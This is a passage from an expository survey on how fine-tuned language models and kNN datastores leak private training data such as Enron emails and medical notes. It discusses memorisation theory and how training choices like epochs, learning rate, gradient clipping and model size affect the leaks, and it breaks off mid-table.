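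In both untargeted counts, however, fine-tuning leaked more than the datastore. On Enron, the datastore produced 591 reconstructions and fine-tuning 620, a gap that could also be noise. On the medical text, the counts were 122 and 769, a gap far too large to be noise of this kind. The May version of the study already contained the claim that the datastore is the greater concern, when the only evidence was from Enron. The December version added the medical results and describes them as confirming the claim, although its own table has the fine-tuned model leaking six times as much on that text.

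The study's results support a narrower conclusion than its abstract states. A private datastore leaks data in addition to whatever a fine-tuned model already leaks. Whether it leaks more than fine-tuning depends on the archive and on what the attacker wants, and in the one comparison with a large difference, the datastore leaked less.

### Why the medical datastore gave up so few records

The 122 medical reconstructions are surprisingly few, given the same system's very good perplexity of 9.70. This may be because a perplexity test always supplies the true preceding text, even after a wrong prediction, whereas during an attack the system has to continue from its own output. One wrong token can then lead it away from the record in the datastore.

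Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, found evidence of such an effect on Wikipedia text. As a GPT-2 kNN-LM generated longer passages, the neighbour probabilities spread over more tokens faster than the language model's own probabilities did. Even on real text, the datastore lowered the probability of the correct token 58% of the time. Perplexity still improved because some of the gains in the other 42% of cases were very large. An attacker who needs a long run of correct tokens therefore benefits less than the average improvement suggests.

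However, Wang and colleagues did not attempt extraction. The same drift should also have protected the Enron emails, but the datastore produced 591 reconstructions from them. Emails may be easier to extract because many are short or end in a disclaimer that appears in thousands of others, so the neighbours match for longer.

The prompts may matter more. Fine-tuning on transcriptions affects everything a model writes, so it may drift into a medical report even when prompted with a snippet of an unrelated web page. A public model with a datastore is more likely to continue the web page, and the neighbours it retrieves then come from many records that have little in common with the prompt. An attacker who began with a heading from the transcriptions, such as "REASON FOR EXAM", would start much closer to the stored text. Nobody has tested this on these systems, but attacks that exploit a known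 format take little effort, so a hospital should not treat the figure of 122 as a measure of how safe its datastore would be.

### Two settings with opposite effects

Huang and colleagues also varied λ and k on the fine-tuned Enron model with the private datastore, and counted the identifiers they could extract at each setting. Raising either one lowered perplexity, but raising λ increased the number of identifiers extracted, while raising k reduced it.

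Under the mixing formula, when all neighbours agree on a token, another token can win only if its probability under the language model is higher by more than λ/(1 − λ). That margin is 0.11 at λ = 0.1, 0.43 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.5. Since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, at λ = 0.5 the language model can no longer change the winning token when all neighbours agree. Giving the neighbours more weight helps with new emails that resemble old ones, but it also leads the model to reproduce the old ones.

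The effect of increasing k depends on how close the additional neighbours are. Suppose the nearest neighbour is the only email that contains a secret, at a squared distance of 1, and all the others are at a squared distance of 6 and are followed by other tokens. The secret's next token gets 95% of the neighbour probability when k = 8 but 13% when k = 1,024, because the small weights of the other neighbours add up. A larger k also improves prediction, since an average over many similar contexts is a better guide to new text than an average over a few. Khandelwal and colleagues found that perplexity on Wikipedia text fell steadily as k grew.

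If the other neighbours are at a squared distance of 12 instead, the secret's token keeps 98% of the weight even with k = 1,024. In the rugby example, likewise, one sentence took 0.998 of the weight among 1,024 neighbours. A large k therefore protects text that resembles much other text in the archive, but does little to protect a distinctive record when the attacker can supply its exact context.

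The trade-off between gain and leak is therefore not fixed, even for one model and one archive. A provider that adjusts only λ must accept worse prediction to reduce the leak, but one that starts with a small k can improve prediction and reduce the leak by raising k. The evidence is a single graph without error bars, which covers identifiers but not reconstructions. The study also tested several defences, such as removing identifiers from the stored text.

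The range of λ tested may also have limited the results in the main tables. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best λ was 0.25 when the datastore held the model's own training text and 0.65 when it held a kind of text the model had not been trained on. A public model with a private datastore fits the second case, but Huang and colleagues tested values only up to 0.5. A higher λ might have improved that system's predictions further, and it would probably have increased leakage.

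### What may change with a larger model

The gain from a datastore tends to shrink as the language model improves. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, added a datastore to GPT-2 models of different sizes and tested them on Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell from 14.84 to 12.55 with the small model, a gain of 0.17 nats, and from 10.56 to 9.76 with the large model, a gain of 0.08 nats.

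Xu and colleagues also found that some of the gain depends little on looking up records. In their main experiment, the datastore held the same text the model had been trained on, as in Huang and colleagues' combined system. They replaced it with a second output layer, which predicts the next token from a different internal vector and is about as large as the model's vocabulary. They estimated that this recovered about 55% of the datastore's gain. They did not measure leakage, so their results don't show whether the extra layer would leak less than a datastore of private emails.

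*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested models with seven to eight billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as GPT-2's small version. A datastore that included Wikipedia articles lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on other Wikipedia articles from 10.63 to 9.74, and that of Llama-3-8B from 9.70 to 9.32. These are gains of 0.09 and 0.04 nats per word, and they would be smaller per token, since many words take more than one token. With a datastore of mathematics textbooks instead, Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia rose to 10.37, which is worse than with no datastore. Similarly, a company that attaches its email archive to a general assistant could make the assistant worse at tasks other than email.

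Wikipedia is a hard test for a datastore, however, because large models have usually been trained on it already. A private archive, such as a hospital's notes, may produce a gain considerably larger than 0.04 nats because its text was not in their training data.

Lower perplexity may also not produce better writing. Wang and colleagues hired three English teachers and editors to compare passages from GPT-2 with and without a datastore. The datastore lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but the evaluators preferred the version without it 51% of the time. Geng and colleagues found that datastores helped with simple tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, but generally hurt performance on tasks that require reasoning. With the Wikipedia datastore, Llama-2-7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1%. Even when Geng and colleagues made sure that the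 correct answer was among the neighbours, Llama-3-8B answered only about half the questions correctly on two sets drawn from Wikipedia.

Neither team tried to extract the stored text from its larger models. The leak may shrink as the perplexity gain does, because a more confident language model's predictions outweigh the neighbours more often. But the model has no basis for confidently predicting the digits of a private phone number, so the neighbours would still determine those.

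## Whether the gain requires memorising individual records

Every system in Huang and colleagues' comparison that predicted private text better also leaked some of it, but the leaked text may not have produced the better predictions. Fine-tuning on a company's email teaches a model patterns that many emails share and details that appear in only one, such as a caller's phone number. If only the shared patterns help predict new email, a provider could in principle keep the whole gain without the leak.

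The claim that the gain does not require memorising individual records is nearly true for phone numbers. But there is a serious theoretical argument that memorisation is necessary for rare cases, such as the one patient in an archive with an unusual disease.

### What one phone number is worth

Take the earlier example of a ten-token secret whose perplexity falls from 1,000 to 1.1 after fine-tuning. If the secret is a phone number that appears only in one 1,000-token email, memorising it saves

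10 × ln(1,000 / 1.1) = 68 nats

or 0.07 nats per token across the email. On held-out email, which does not contain the number, it saves nothing.

Memorising phone numbers would save little even on the training text. Huang and colleagues found phone numbers in 1,921 of about 500,000 Enron emails. A saving of 68 nats in each of those emails averages about a quarter of a nat per email across the archive, which is less than the 0.38 nats per token that fine-tuning saved on held-out mail. Even if the search missed nine numbers in ten, phone numbers could explain very little of what the model learned.

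A memorised number can also make held-out perplexity worse. If the model gives it a 39% chance, as a perplexity of 1.1 implies, after a stock phrase such as "call me at", all other continuations have to share the remaining 61%. That adds about 0.49 nats to the loss whenever a different number follows. The memorised number would have to be the right one about once in 140 times to break even. (A model that also uses the sender's name to decide which number comes next avoids most of this cost.)

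### Text that recurs across the split

The exception is text that appears in both the training and the held-out emails. If the phone number belongs to a signature, storing it saves 68 nats in every held-out email with that signature. Forwarded messages matter more because they are longer. Suppose one in ten held-out emails includes a 200-token message that also appears in the training emails, and memorising it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats each to 0.1. If the emails average 1,000 tokens, held-out loss falls by 0.058 nats per token. Memorised text would then account for about 15% of a 0.38-nat gain.

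Whether the gain requires memorising individual records depends on what counts as a record. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For each document, they compared how accurately its tokens were predicted by models that had trained on it and models that had not. Training on one all-capitals news text raised accuracy on that text by 65 percentage points. The rise was under 4 points for an article about stock options, because the data contained many near-copies of the article from which the models could learn its wording.

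Zhang and colleagues' measure filters out common text, as intended. But a signature that appears in a thousand emails would also score close to zero, because leaving out one email leaves 999 copies. An attacker could still extract the phone number in that signature. A company can avoid this problem by treating everything one person sent as a single record. Leaving out that record removes nearly all the copies, and the number then shows up as memorised.

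### Comparing a model with its twin

Few providers can train 400 models to audit one. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, need only two. They split the private archive at random into halves, train the target model on one half, and train a twin on the other half with the same procedure. For each token in the target's half, the target reference advantage (TRA) is

TRA = ln p_target(token | preceding text) − ln p_twin(token | preceding text)

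and the score for a passage is the average over its tokens. A phrase that is common in both halves becomes more probable under both models, so it cancels out. A phone number with a perplexity of 1.1 under the target and 1,000 under the twin has an advantage of 6.8 nats per token. If accuracy is replaced by log-probability, the expected score equals Zhang and colleagues' measure, although a single pair of models gives a noisy estimate of it.

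Averaged over all training tokens, the expected advantage also equals the generalisation gap, which is a model's held-out loss minus its training loss. The advantage on a random record from the target's half is the twin's loss on that record minus the target's. The twin never saw the record, so its expected loss there is its held-out loss. Both models had the same training procedure and a random half of the same archive, so their expected held-out losses are equal. The expected advantage is therefore the target's expected held-out loss minus its expected training loss.

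The proof assumes that records are independent draws from one source, but emails are not independent because they share threads and signatures. With a random split, the result still holds for held-out mail that overlaps with the training mail as much as the two halves of the split overlap with each other, but not for mail from people who do not appear in the training mail.

Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a twin for their medical model, but their losses roughly indicate its average memorisation. Between the first and third passes through the notes, the gap between held-out and training loss grew from about 0.22 to 0.33 nats per token, if the two losses are comparable. Since held-out prediction did not improve, the extra passes only increased memorisation.

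A high advantage does not always mean useless memorisation, and a low one does not always mean safety:

| What the model stores | Target reference advantage | Effect on held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number in one email | High | None, or slightly worse |
| Phone number in a signature found in both halves | Near zero | Better |
| Legal disclaimer found in both halves | Near zero | Better |
| Treatment of a rare disease, described in one note | High | Better if another such patient turns up |

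Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid the problem with signatures by keeping each record's sensitive information in only one half. The rare disease is harder to deal with because the memorised detail may be what the hospital wants the model to learn.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model may need to memorise individual examples to predict well. Data often consist of a few common groups and a long tail of rare ones, so in a sample of n examples, many groups appear exactly once. Some of these groups are so rare that the model will probably never see them again, and memorising their examples doesn't help. Others make up about one in n of all cases, so memorising the single example noticeably improves predictions on future ones. The model can't tell from one example which kind of group it came from, so it has to memorise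 all such examples to avoid missing the useful ones.

Feldman turns this into a price for each example the learner fails to fit:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a group's frequency, and τ₁ is the average frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. In Feldman's example there are 50,000 groups, the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i, and the learner trains on n = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%.

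Feldman's learner only has to memorise a label, such as the diagnosis. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which an accurate learner has to store nearly the whole example, including details that are useless for prediction.

One of these tasks is a simplified version of language modelling. Each group has a hidden string of d random bits. A training example names the group and shows the start of its string up to a random point, and the test asks for the next bit after a different random point. Since the learner cannot know where the test will stop, it has to keep everything it saw. If the strings contain no noise and the learner's error is within ε of the best possible, it must retain roughly

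(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

from a single example. The first factor is the average length of an example, and h is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event. For strings of 1,000 bits and an ε of one percentage point, this is about 430 of an average 500 bits.

In their other task, the learner assigns each new example to a group. Each example has d yes-or-no features. The group fixes a few of them and the rest are random, but the learner can't tell which are which from one example, so it has to store a large share of the random ones too. A hospital's only note on a rare infection presents a similar problem. It might mention a fever, a new drug and a job at a tannery, and any of these could be what identifies the next case.

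Brown, Bun and colleagues measure storage as the mutual information I(X; M | P). This is the amount by which access to the model M reduces uncertainty about the dataset X for someone who already knows P, the distribution the data came from. The mutual information is zero for a model that contains only general patterns. In their tasks, it must grow in proportion to nd, the size of the entire dataset.

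### How far the theorems carry to ordinary text

None of these results is about perplexity, which depends on the probability a model gives the right answer. Feldman counts wrong answers, as do Brown, Bun and colleagues. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) argue that the results are still relevant because a language model is effectively a classifier that chooses the next token, and contexts with similar meanings form groups, many of them rare. Their argument is plausible but not a proof. For perplexity, the expected benefit of storing a rare fact is the probability that it comes up again times the nats saved when it does, minus the expected loss from predicting it when something else follows. This benefit is much larger for a rare treatment than for a phone number.

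The theorems give little reason to store phone numbers. How much a model loses by ignoring a one-off example depends on how often similar examples recur, and a caller's number hardly ever recurs in other people's mail. Feldman shows that the loss is negligible when few groups have a frequency near one in n. Feldman's learner also cannot tell useful one-offs from useless ones, whereas a language model can recognise a phone number by its format. The note about the tannery worker is different, because the details that make it useful for the next patient may also be enough for a neighbour to recognise the worker, even if the note contains no name.

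The required memorisation also shrinks quickly as the number of examples from each group grows. Brown, Bun and colleagues' main result depends on a sample in which a large share of the groups appear only once. Feldman and colleagues extend the analysis to n examples from the same group. When each group is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cluster in d dimensions, the memorisation needed for useful accuracy is proportional to d/n, so four examples require a quarter as much as one. In Brown, Bun and colleagues' feature task, it is roughly proportional to d/2²ⁿ, so four examples require a sixty-fourth as much as one. Both figures ignore logarithmic factors and hold only while n is small compared with d. A model trained on several hospitals' pooled records could therefore need less memorisation for the same accuracy, at least for diseases that each hospital sees only once.

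Public pretraining probably also reduces the need to memorise records. Brown, Bun and colleagues note that a learner given the exact distribution could write down the best model without using the data. A model trained on the medical literature has learned far less than the exact distribution of one hospital's notes, but it has learned that a fever is a symptom and that a patient's job is usually irrelevant. Their proofs also assume that groups are unrelated, which they call "a significant simplification" for natural language. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without that assumption. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, it is unclear how far the results apply to more typical datasets.

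Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experimental test with language models in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuning models on artificial languages with known grammars. They counted a string as memorised if the model's loss on it fell below the lowest loss the model could reach with that string left out of training. When test loss was lowest, the models had memorised nearly all the training strings in one language and a sizeable share in another. Increasing the training set from 16 strings to 1,024 improved prediction and reduced memorisation, as the theory would suggest.

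I think Ghosh and colleagues go too far in concluding that some memorisation is unavoidable when a model learns a language as well as it can. Their test counts any advantage above zero as memorisation, however small, and their result covers only ordinary training. When they temporarily dropped the strings a model had already learned, memorisation fell and average test loss stayed the same or improved. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also removed most of the memorisation of private details with little increase in held-out loss, using a penalty based on their score. Models evidently memorise more in ordinary training than the gain requires, though neither result shows that the gain requires no memorisation.

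A model that must store information does not necessarily have to reveal it. The theorems are about the number of bits stored in the weights and do not prove that an attacker with limited queries could recover them. Brown, Bun and colleagues recovered more than 97% of the bits of one-off examples from simple classifiers, but they used synthetic data built to fit their theory.

### Whether a model runs out of room

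A model with limited capacity might have to drop individual details and keep the shared patterns. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that capacity by training small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens. These have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them is memorisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the total bits memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. A similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up.

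Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text. They counted as memorised only the bits by which a model compressed a passage better than a reference model trained on much more data. Once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, memorisation of individual passages fell and held-out loss began to improve. They suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has to rely on what the passages have in common. After all duplicates were removed, models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so they attribute the remaining extraction to generalisation.

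This is reassuring about the average passage in a huge web dataset, but private archives are usually small compared with the models trained on them. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Ronaghi and colleagues' nine-billion-parameter model could hold about 32 billion bits. At the model's held-out loss of about 0.6 bits per token, their billion tokens of notes contain roughly 0.6 billion bits. Pretraining had presumably used much of the model's capacity already, and the capacity estimate extrapolates from models hundreds of times smaller, but the notes would need only about 2% of the total.

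Identifiers take even less capacity to store. The 1,621 distinct phone numbers that Huang and colleagues found in the Enron emails would take about 54,000 bits if each were ten random digits. That is about 0.01% of the capacity of the small version of GPT-2 at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 0.05% at 0.8 bits. A provider therefore cannot assume that a model is too small to memorise them.

However, memorised information is not always extractable. In some of Morris and colleagues' runs, an attacker could reliably identify training passages (with an F1 score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance) but could not extract any of them.

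### Scoring private tokens separately

*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) measures utility as test loss on non-sensitive tokens and privacy as training loss on sensitive ones, such as those in phone numbers. A higher loss on the sensitive tokens means better privacy. GPT-4 labelled the sensitive tokens, and 75% of the 40 people in a survey rated its labels accurate.

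They fine-tuned three models, Pythia 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, on simulated chats between customers and a support bot. Test loss on all tokens was lowest after 4, 2 and 2 epochs respectively, while test loss on non-sensitive tokens alone was lowest after 5, 6 and 6. A likely reason is that the models had begun to predict names and order numbers from the training chats, which were wrong for new customers, while their predictions of ordinary wording were still improving.

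The new score therefore makes the gain look larger, but it can also lead a provider to leak more. A provider who used it to choose the number of epochs would train Gemma and Llama 2 for three times as long, and the loss on sensitive training tokens kept falling with further training. The old score happened to favour stopping earlier, because it penalised predictions of memorised names in the wrong places.

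Das and colleagues argue that earlier work exaggerated the privacy threat by counting all memorised text alike. They took 5,000 strings that previous researchers had listed as memorised by a Pythia model and asked GPT-4 to guess where each came from. It assigned 65% to GitHub, which supplied under 8% of the training data, and only 0.3% to the Enron emails. Many of the strings were code, licence text or number sequences. GPT-4 identified the source correctly for 78% of test strings, so these shares are approximate, but the pattern is convincing. The finding is less reassuring for a hospital, whose archive contains patient notes instead of code.

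The separate scores also changed how training methods compared. Full fine-tuning improved utility but greatly reduced privacy. Training an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model reached similar utility while keeping the loss on sensitive tokens much higher in the two smaller models. This advantage shrank with Llama 2 as training continued.

Training loss on sensitive tokens is still a weak measure of leakage. It has no twin or other reference to show what the model could have predicted without the record. An average can also hide the memorisation of one patient's details, since it can be high even when the model predicts a few numbers with a perplexity of 1.1.

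Leaving sensitive tokens out of the utility score is also a choice about what the model is for. In the "Send it to Dana" example, the whole gain came from predicting a name, so this score would show no gain. Such a score suits a hospital that wants better summaries, but people who use an email autocompleter may well want it to suggest their colleagues' names.

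## What makes a fine-tuned model leak more or less

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model memorise more than it needs to predict well, so a provider may be able to reduce the leak by changing how it trains the model. Some training choices affect only the leak, but others also affect how well the model predicts new text, and for those the provider has to weigh better prediction against the leak.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied these choices one at a time, mostly on Pythia models with 70 million to about a billion parameters, using three datasets. One is a public collection of student essays in which the publishers had replaced names, email addresses and phone numbers with realistic substitutes. The model trains on every word. APEX contains files on invented job applicants, and the model learns to copy out an applicant's email address, phone number and postal address. MedCase pairs real published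 case reports with made-up patient identifiers, and the model learns to give the diagnosis.

To test APEX and MedCase for memorisation, the team removes the file or case report and leaves only the identifying details, so a right answer has to come from memory. They score each secret in up to four ways, such as by its probability or exposure. For each type of score, they calculate the AUC, which is the chance that a secret from the training data scores higher than a similar secret that was not in that data. They rescale the AUC as 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, called separation below, which is 0 at chance and 1 when the score separates the two groups perfectly. High separation is evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't show that an attacker could extract the secret.

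### Training length

Training usually stops at the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out text. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' runs, memorisation kept rising until about ten times that epoch and then levelled off. Training past the lowest-loss epoch therefore increases leakage without improving perplexity. In 35 pairs of runs on a version of APEX, models stopped at that epoch assigned secrets from their training data 2.6 times the probability of unseen ones, compared with 112 times for models trained longer.

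Scores for the secrets got worse with longer training in at least 32 of the 35 pairs, but scores averaged over every token did so in only 23 or 24. An evaluator who looks at whole documents can therefore miss the effect.

Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) found earlier evidence of the same pattern in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text and Enron emails. They describe a "memorization only" phase, in which held-out perplexity stays about the same while a membership inference attack identifies more and more of the training examples. A provider that monitors only perplexity during this phase sees no harm in continuing to train.

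The epoch with the lowest held-out loss may be later than necessary. In two runs of the billion-parameter Pythia on the essays, held-out loss after the first and second epochs differed by less than 0.02 nats per token, while leakage differed by about a factor of two. For comparison, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Enron mail gained 0.38 nats. Most providers would presumably accept a loss 0.02 nats higher to halve the leak, so it makes sense to choose the earliest epoch whose loss is close to the best.

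### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Memorisation rose with the learning rate on all three test sets, even when each run stopped at its own best epoch.

A higher learning rate might just mean more training in fewer steps, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates still memorised more. On MedCase, once training loss was close to zero in every run, separation by probability differed by 0.3 to 0.4 between the lowest and highest rates.

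The size of the effect depends on the score. The target reference advantage subtracts the predictions of a twin model trained at the same rate on other records, and by this score the gap on MedCase was only about 0.1 or less. A high rate makes a model more confident about everything it has trained on, and the subtraction removes that general increase. The smaller figure is therefore the better estimate of what the model learned about particular records. The larger figure also matters because an attacker who samples from the model benefits from the secret's full probability, whatever its source.

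Held-out loss also got worse as the learning rate rose, slightly at first and then sharply at the highest rate tested. Training at a low rate takes more computing time, however. The smallest Pythia took nine to ten epochs to reach its best loss on the essays at the lowest rate, and three to five at higher ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not know why models trained at a lower rate memorise less at the same level of fit.

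### The size of the archive

Models memorised more of each record when they had fewer records to learn from. After a fixed amount of training on the APEX files of 20 applicants, those applicants' secrets were about 5,500 times as probable as unseen ones. After the same amount of training on 2,198 applicants, the ratio was 2.7.

Small archives leak more, according to Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, because any one record has more influence on the weights and the model finds fewer general patterns to pick up in place of the details. Extra passes over the data do not fully explain the difference. On the essays and APEX, small training sets did not need more epochs to reach their best loss, though on MedCase they needed a few more.

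Unlike most of these factors, adding data lowers each record's risk of leaking and usually improves prediction too. They therefore advise providers to pool as much data as possible. But pooling may not reduce the number of leaks. If a hospital pools data from ten times as many patients and each patient's risk falls by a factor of five, twice as many patients' secrets leak. Pooling also exposes every contributor's patients to anyone who can query the shared model.

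### Rare secrets in ordinary text

Early stopping works least well for the records that most need protecting. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed this with a training set of 2,000 examples, most of which asked for details that the model could copy from an applicant's file. Twenty instead asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that was not in the file, so the model could answer only by memorising it.

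A model trained on the 20 examples alone reached its lowest held-out loss after one epoch, because there was nothing general to learn. When the 20 were mixed with ordinary examples, the held-out loss kept improving for about ten epochs, and each epoch gave the model another chance to memorise the 20 secret numbers. For the 70-million-parameter model, the secrets' probability relative to unseen numbers ended up 66 times as high as after training on the 20 alone. For the 160-million-parameter model, it was 15 times as high. These figures are rough because results varied a lot between runs.

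Here the leak is a by-product of training that improves prediction. Stopping after one epoch would protect the 20 numbers, but the model would miss most of what it could learn from the other 1,980 examples.

A company's email likewise combines details that nobody can predict from the surrounding words, such as phone numbers, with ordinary wording that the model predicts better as it trains. Memorisation rose from the start on the essays, but on APEX, where the model trains only on the private details, it stayed flat until the best epoch.

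The problem may be smaller for larger models. In similar mixtures, with medical cases hidden among ordinary files, the effect disappeared for the billion-parameter Pythia and for Llama-3.1-8B, which learned the ordinary task in one or two epochs.

How much a model memorises depends on whether it can work the secret out. In another version of APEX, a hidden rule turned details in the file into a portal number. The models learned the rule when it was easy and memorised almost nothing by their best epoch, but when it was too hard, they memorised which number belonged to which applicant. This may partly explain why Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found large differences in memorisation between fine-tuning tasks.

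### Repetition

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a secret has to appear before an attacker can extract it, which separation scores do not show. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks plus 800 canaries, each an email address or phone number with the text that precedes it. Each canary appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the data. The models trained for three epochs, so they processed a canary with ten copies 30 times.

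The attacker gives the model the text that precedes the secret and succeeds if the secret appears anywhere in the model's greedy output. The table shows the percentage of secrets extracted, averaged over three training runs. Clipping is explained below.

| Model | Training | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
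| | Clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| | Clipped | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| | Clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
| VaultGemma-1B | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| | Clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |

Leakage rises steeply with repetition in every model, but some models need many more copies of a secret than others before it starts. After ordinary training with ten copies of each secret, Gemma-2-2B leaked 88% of the secrets and Gemma-3-1B leaked 1%. These tests used different secrets for each number of copies, so the team also inserted the same 50 secrets into Gemma-2-2B at different frequencies. Extraction rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

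The differences in the table reflect the training recipe as well as the model, so they don't establish that Gemma-3-1B and VaultGemma-1B are safer to fine-tune. VaultGemma's developers pretrained it with differential privacy, but that protects only the pretraining text. In a separate test, Noor and colleagues trained each model with settings chosen for its performance on the tasks. Extraction at ten copies rose from 0% to 96% for VaultGemma and from 1% to 94% for Gemma-3. Gemma-3 even leaked 30% of the secrets that appeared only once, though this figure varied widely between runs. The paper doesn't specify these settings, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

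The leakier recipe improved VaultGemma's accuracy only slightly, from 54% to 60% at judging whether one sentence follows from another and from 89% to 91% at classifying news stories. Clipping under the original recipe raised accuracy on the sentence task to 64%, and the model didn't leak any secret that had ten copies.

It is less clear how far these results apply to real archives. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that the frequency of a personal identifier is a poor predictor of whether a model memorises it. Noor and colleagues repeated each secret with the same words before it, but in natural text, frequent identifiers also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the variety of sentences they appear in. An email signature is much closer to their test than a name that appears in many different sentences.

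Repeated wording affects memorisation in natural text. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) compared passages a model had memorised with others that had been about equally easy for it to learn. On most of their datasets, the memorised passages shared far more eight-token phrases with the rest of the training text. The Enron emails were an exception for one model, probably because nearly all of them share short template phrases, but the pattern held when the researchers counted 32-token phrases instead.

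Unlike a high learning rate, memorising repeated text can improve held-out perplexity, as with signatures that recur in new mail.

### Gradient clipping

Training uses the gradient for each example to adjust the weights so that the model predicts that example better. Clipping shrinks any gradient above a set size, which limits how much any single example can affect an update.

In Noor and colleagues' test, clipping cut the extraction rate at ten copies from 64% to 2% for LLaMA and from 88% to 41% for Gemma-2. At 50 copies, it made no difference for either model and raised Gemma-3's extraction rate from 62% to 83%. Clipping probably fails at high repetition because it limits the change from each copy separately, and 50 copies can still add up to a large change. This does not explain why Gemma-3's rate rose.

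Clipping cost almost nothing in accuracy. The largest drop on any of the three tasks was 0.2 percentage points, and most scores improved. The team did not report perplexity for this comparison, but on this evidence clipping is worth trying, provided the provider tests for leaks afterwards. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had less success with it, as their clipped models memorised about as much as the unclipped ones. (Adding noise to the clipped gradients produces differentially private training, with which Noor and colleagues extracted nothing.)

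### Model size

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* found in 2022 that larger models memorise more of their pretraining text. Whether they also memorise more of their fine-tuning data depends on how the learning rate and stopping point are chosen for the comparison.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size at the best epoch. On the essays, the billion-parameter model memorised the most when all sizes used the same learning rate. When they cut its rate to a tenth of the others', it memorised less than the 70-million-parameter model, which shows the effect of the lower rate rather than of size. On MedCase, larger models generally memorised more. With 20 cases, separation rose from about 0.3 for the smallest model to about 0.8 for those with 410 million parameters or more, although this rests on 20 secrets and one run per size.

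Borkar and colleagues found a clearer trend in Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The share of passages that a model reproduced word for word grew as N^0.39 to N^0.83, where N is the number of parameters. Over that 28-fold range of sizes, the share would grow by a factor of about 4 to 16. In their standard setup, they trained every model for one epoch at the same learning rate, which is similar to the condition in which the largest model memorised the essays most. The 14-billion-parameter model also reproduced 93 to 95% of the passages that the smallest model did.

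Larger models reach lower perplexity. On the essays, held-out loss was about 3.5 nats per token for the smallest Pythia and 2.7 for the billion-parameter one, though much of that difference comes from the larger model's better pretraining. With its lower learning rate, the larger model predicted better and memorised less. But a provider that moves to a larger model and keeps the same training recipe should expect more leakage.

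Comparisons between languages have a similar weakness. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026) fine-tuned models on medical texts in four languages. With five-word prompts, they extracted over 8,000 distinct passages in Italian and fewer than 1,000 in English. But they used a different base model for each language, so the models may account for much of the difference.

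### Which weights to train

Fine-tuning does not have to change the whole model. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared training all of GPT-2 with training only its output layer and with training adapters. They measured leakage with a membership inference attack, set so that it wrongly flagged at most 10% of examples. These are their results on Wikipedia text, at checkpoints chosen to have similar perplexity:

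| Weights trained | Number trained | Held-out perplexity | Training examples identified |
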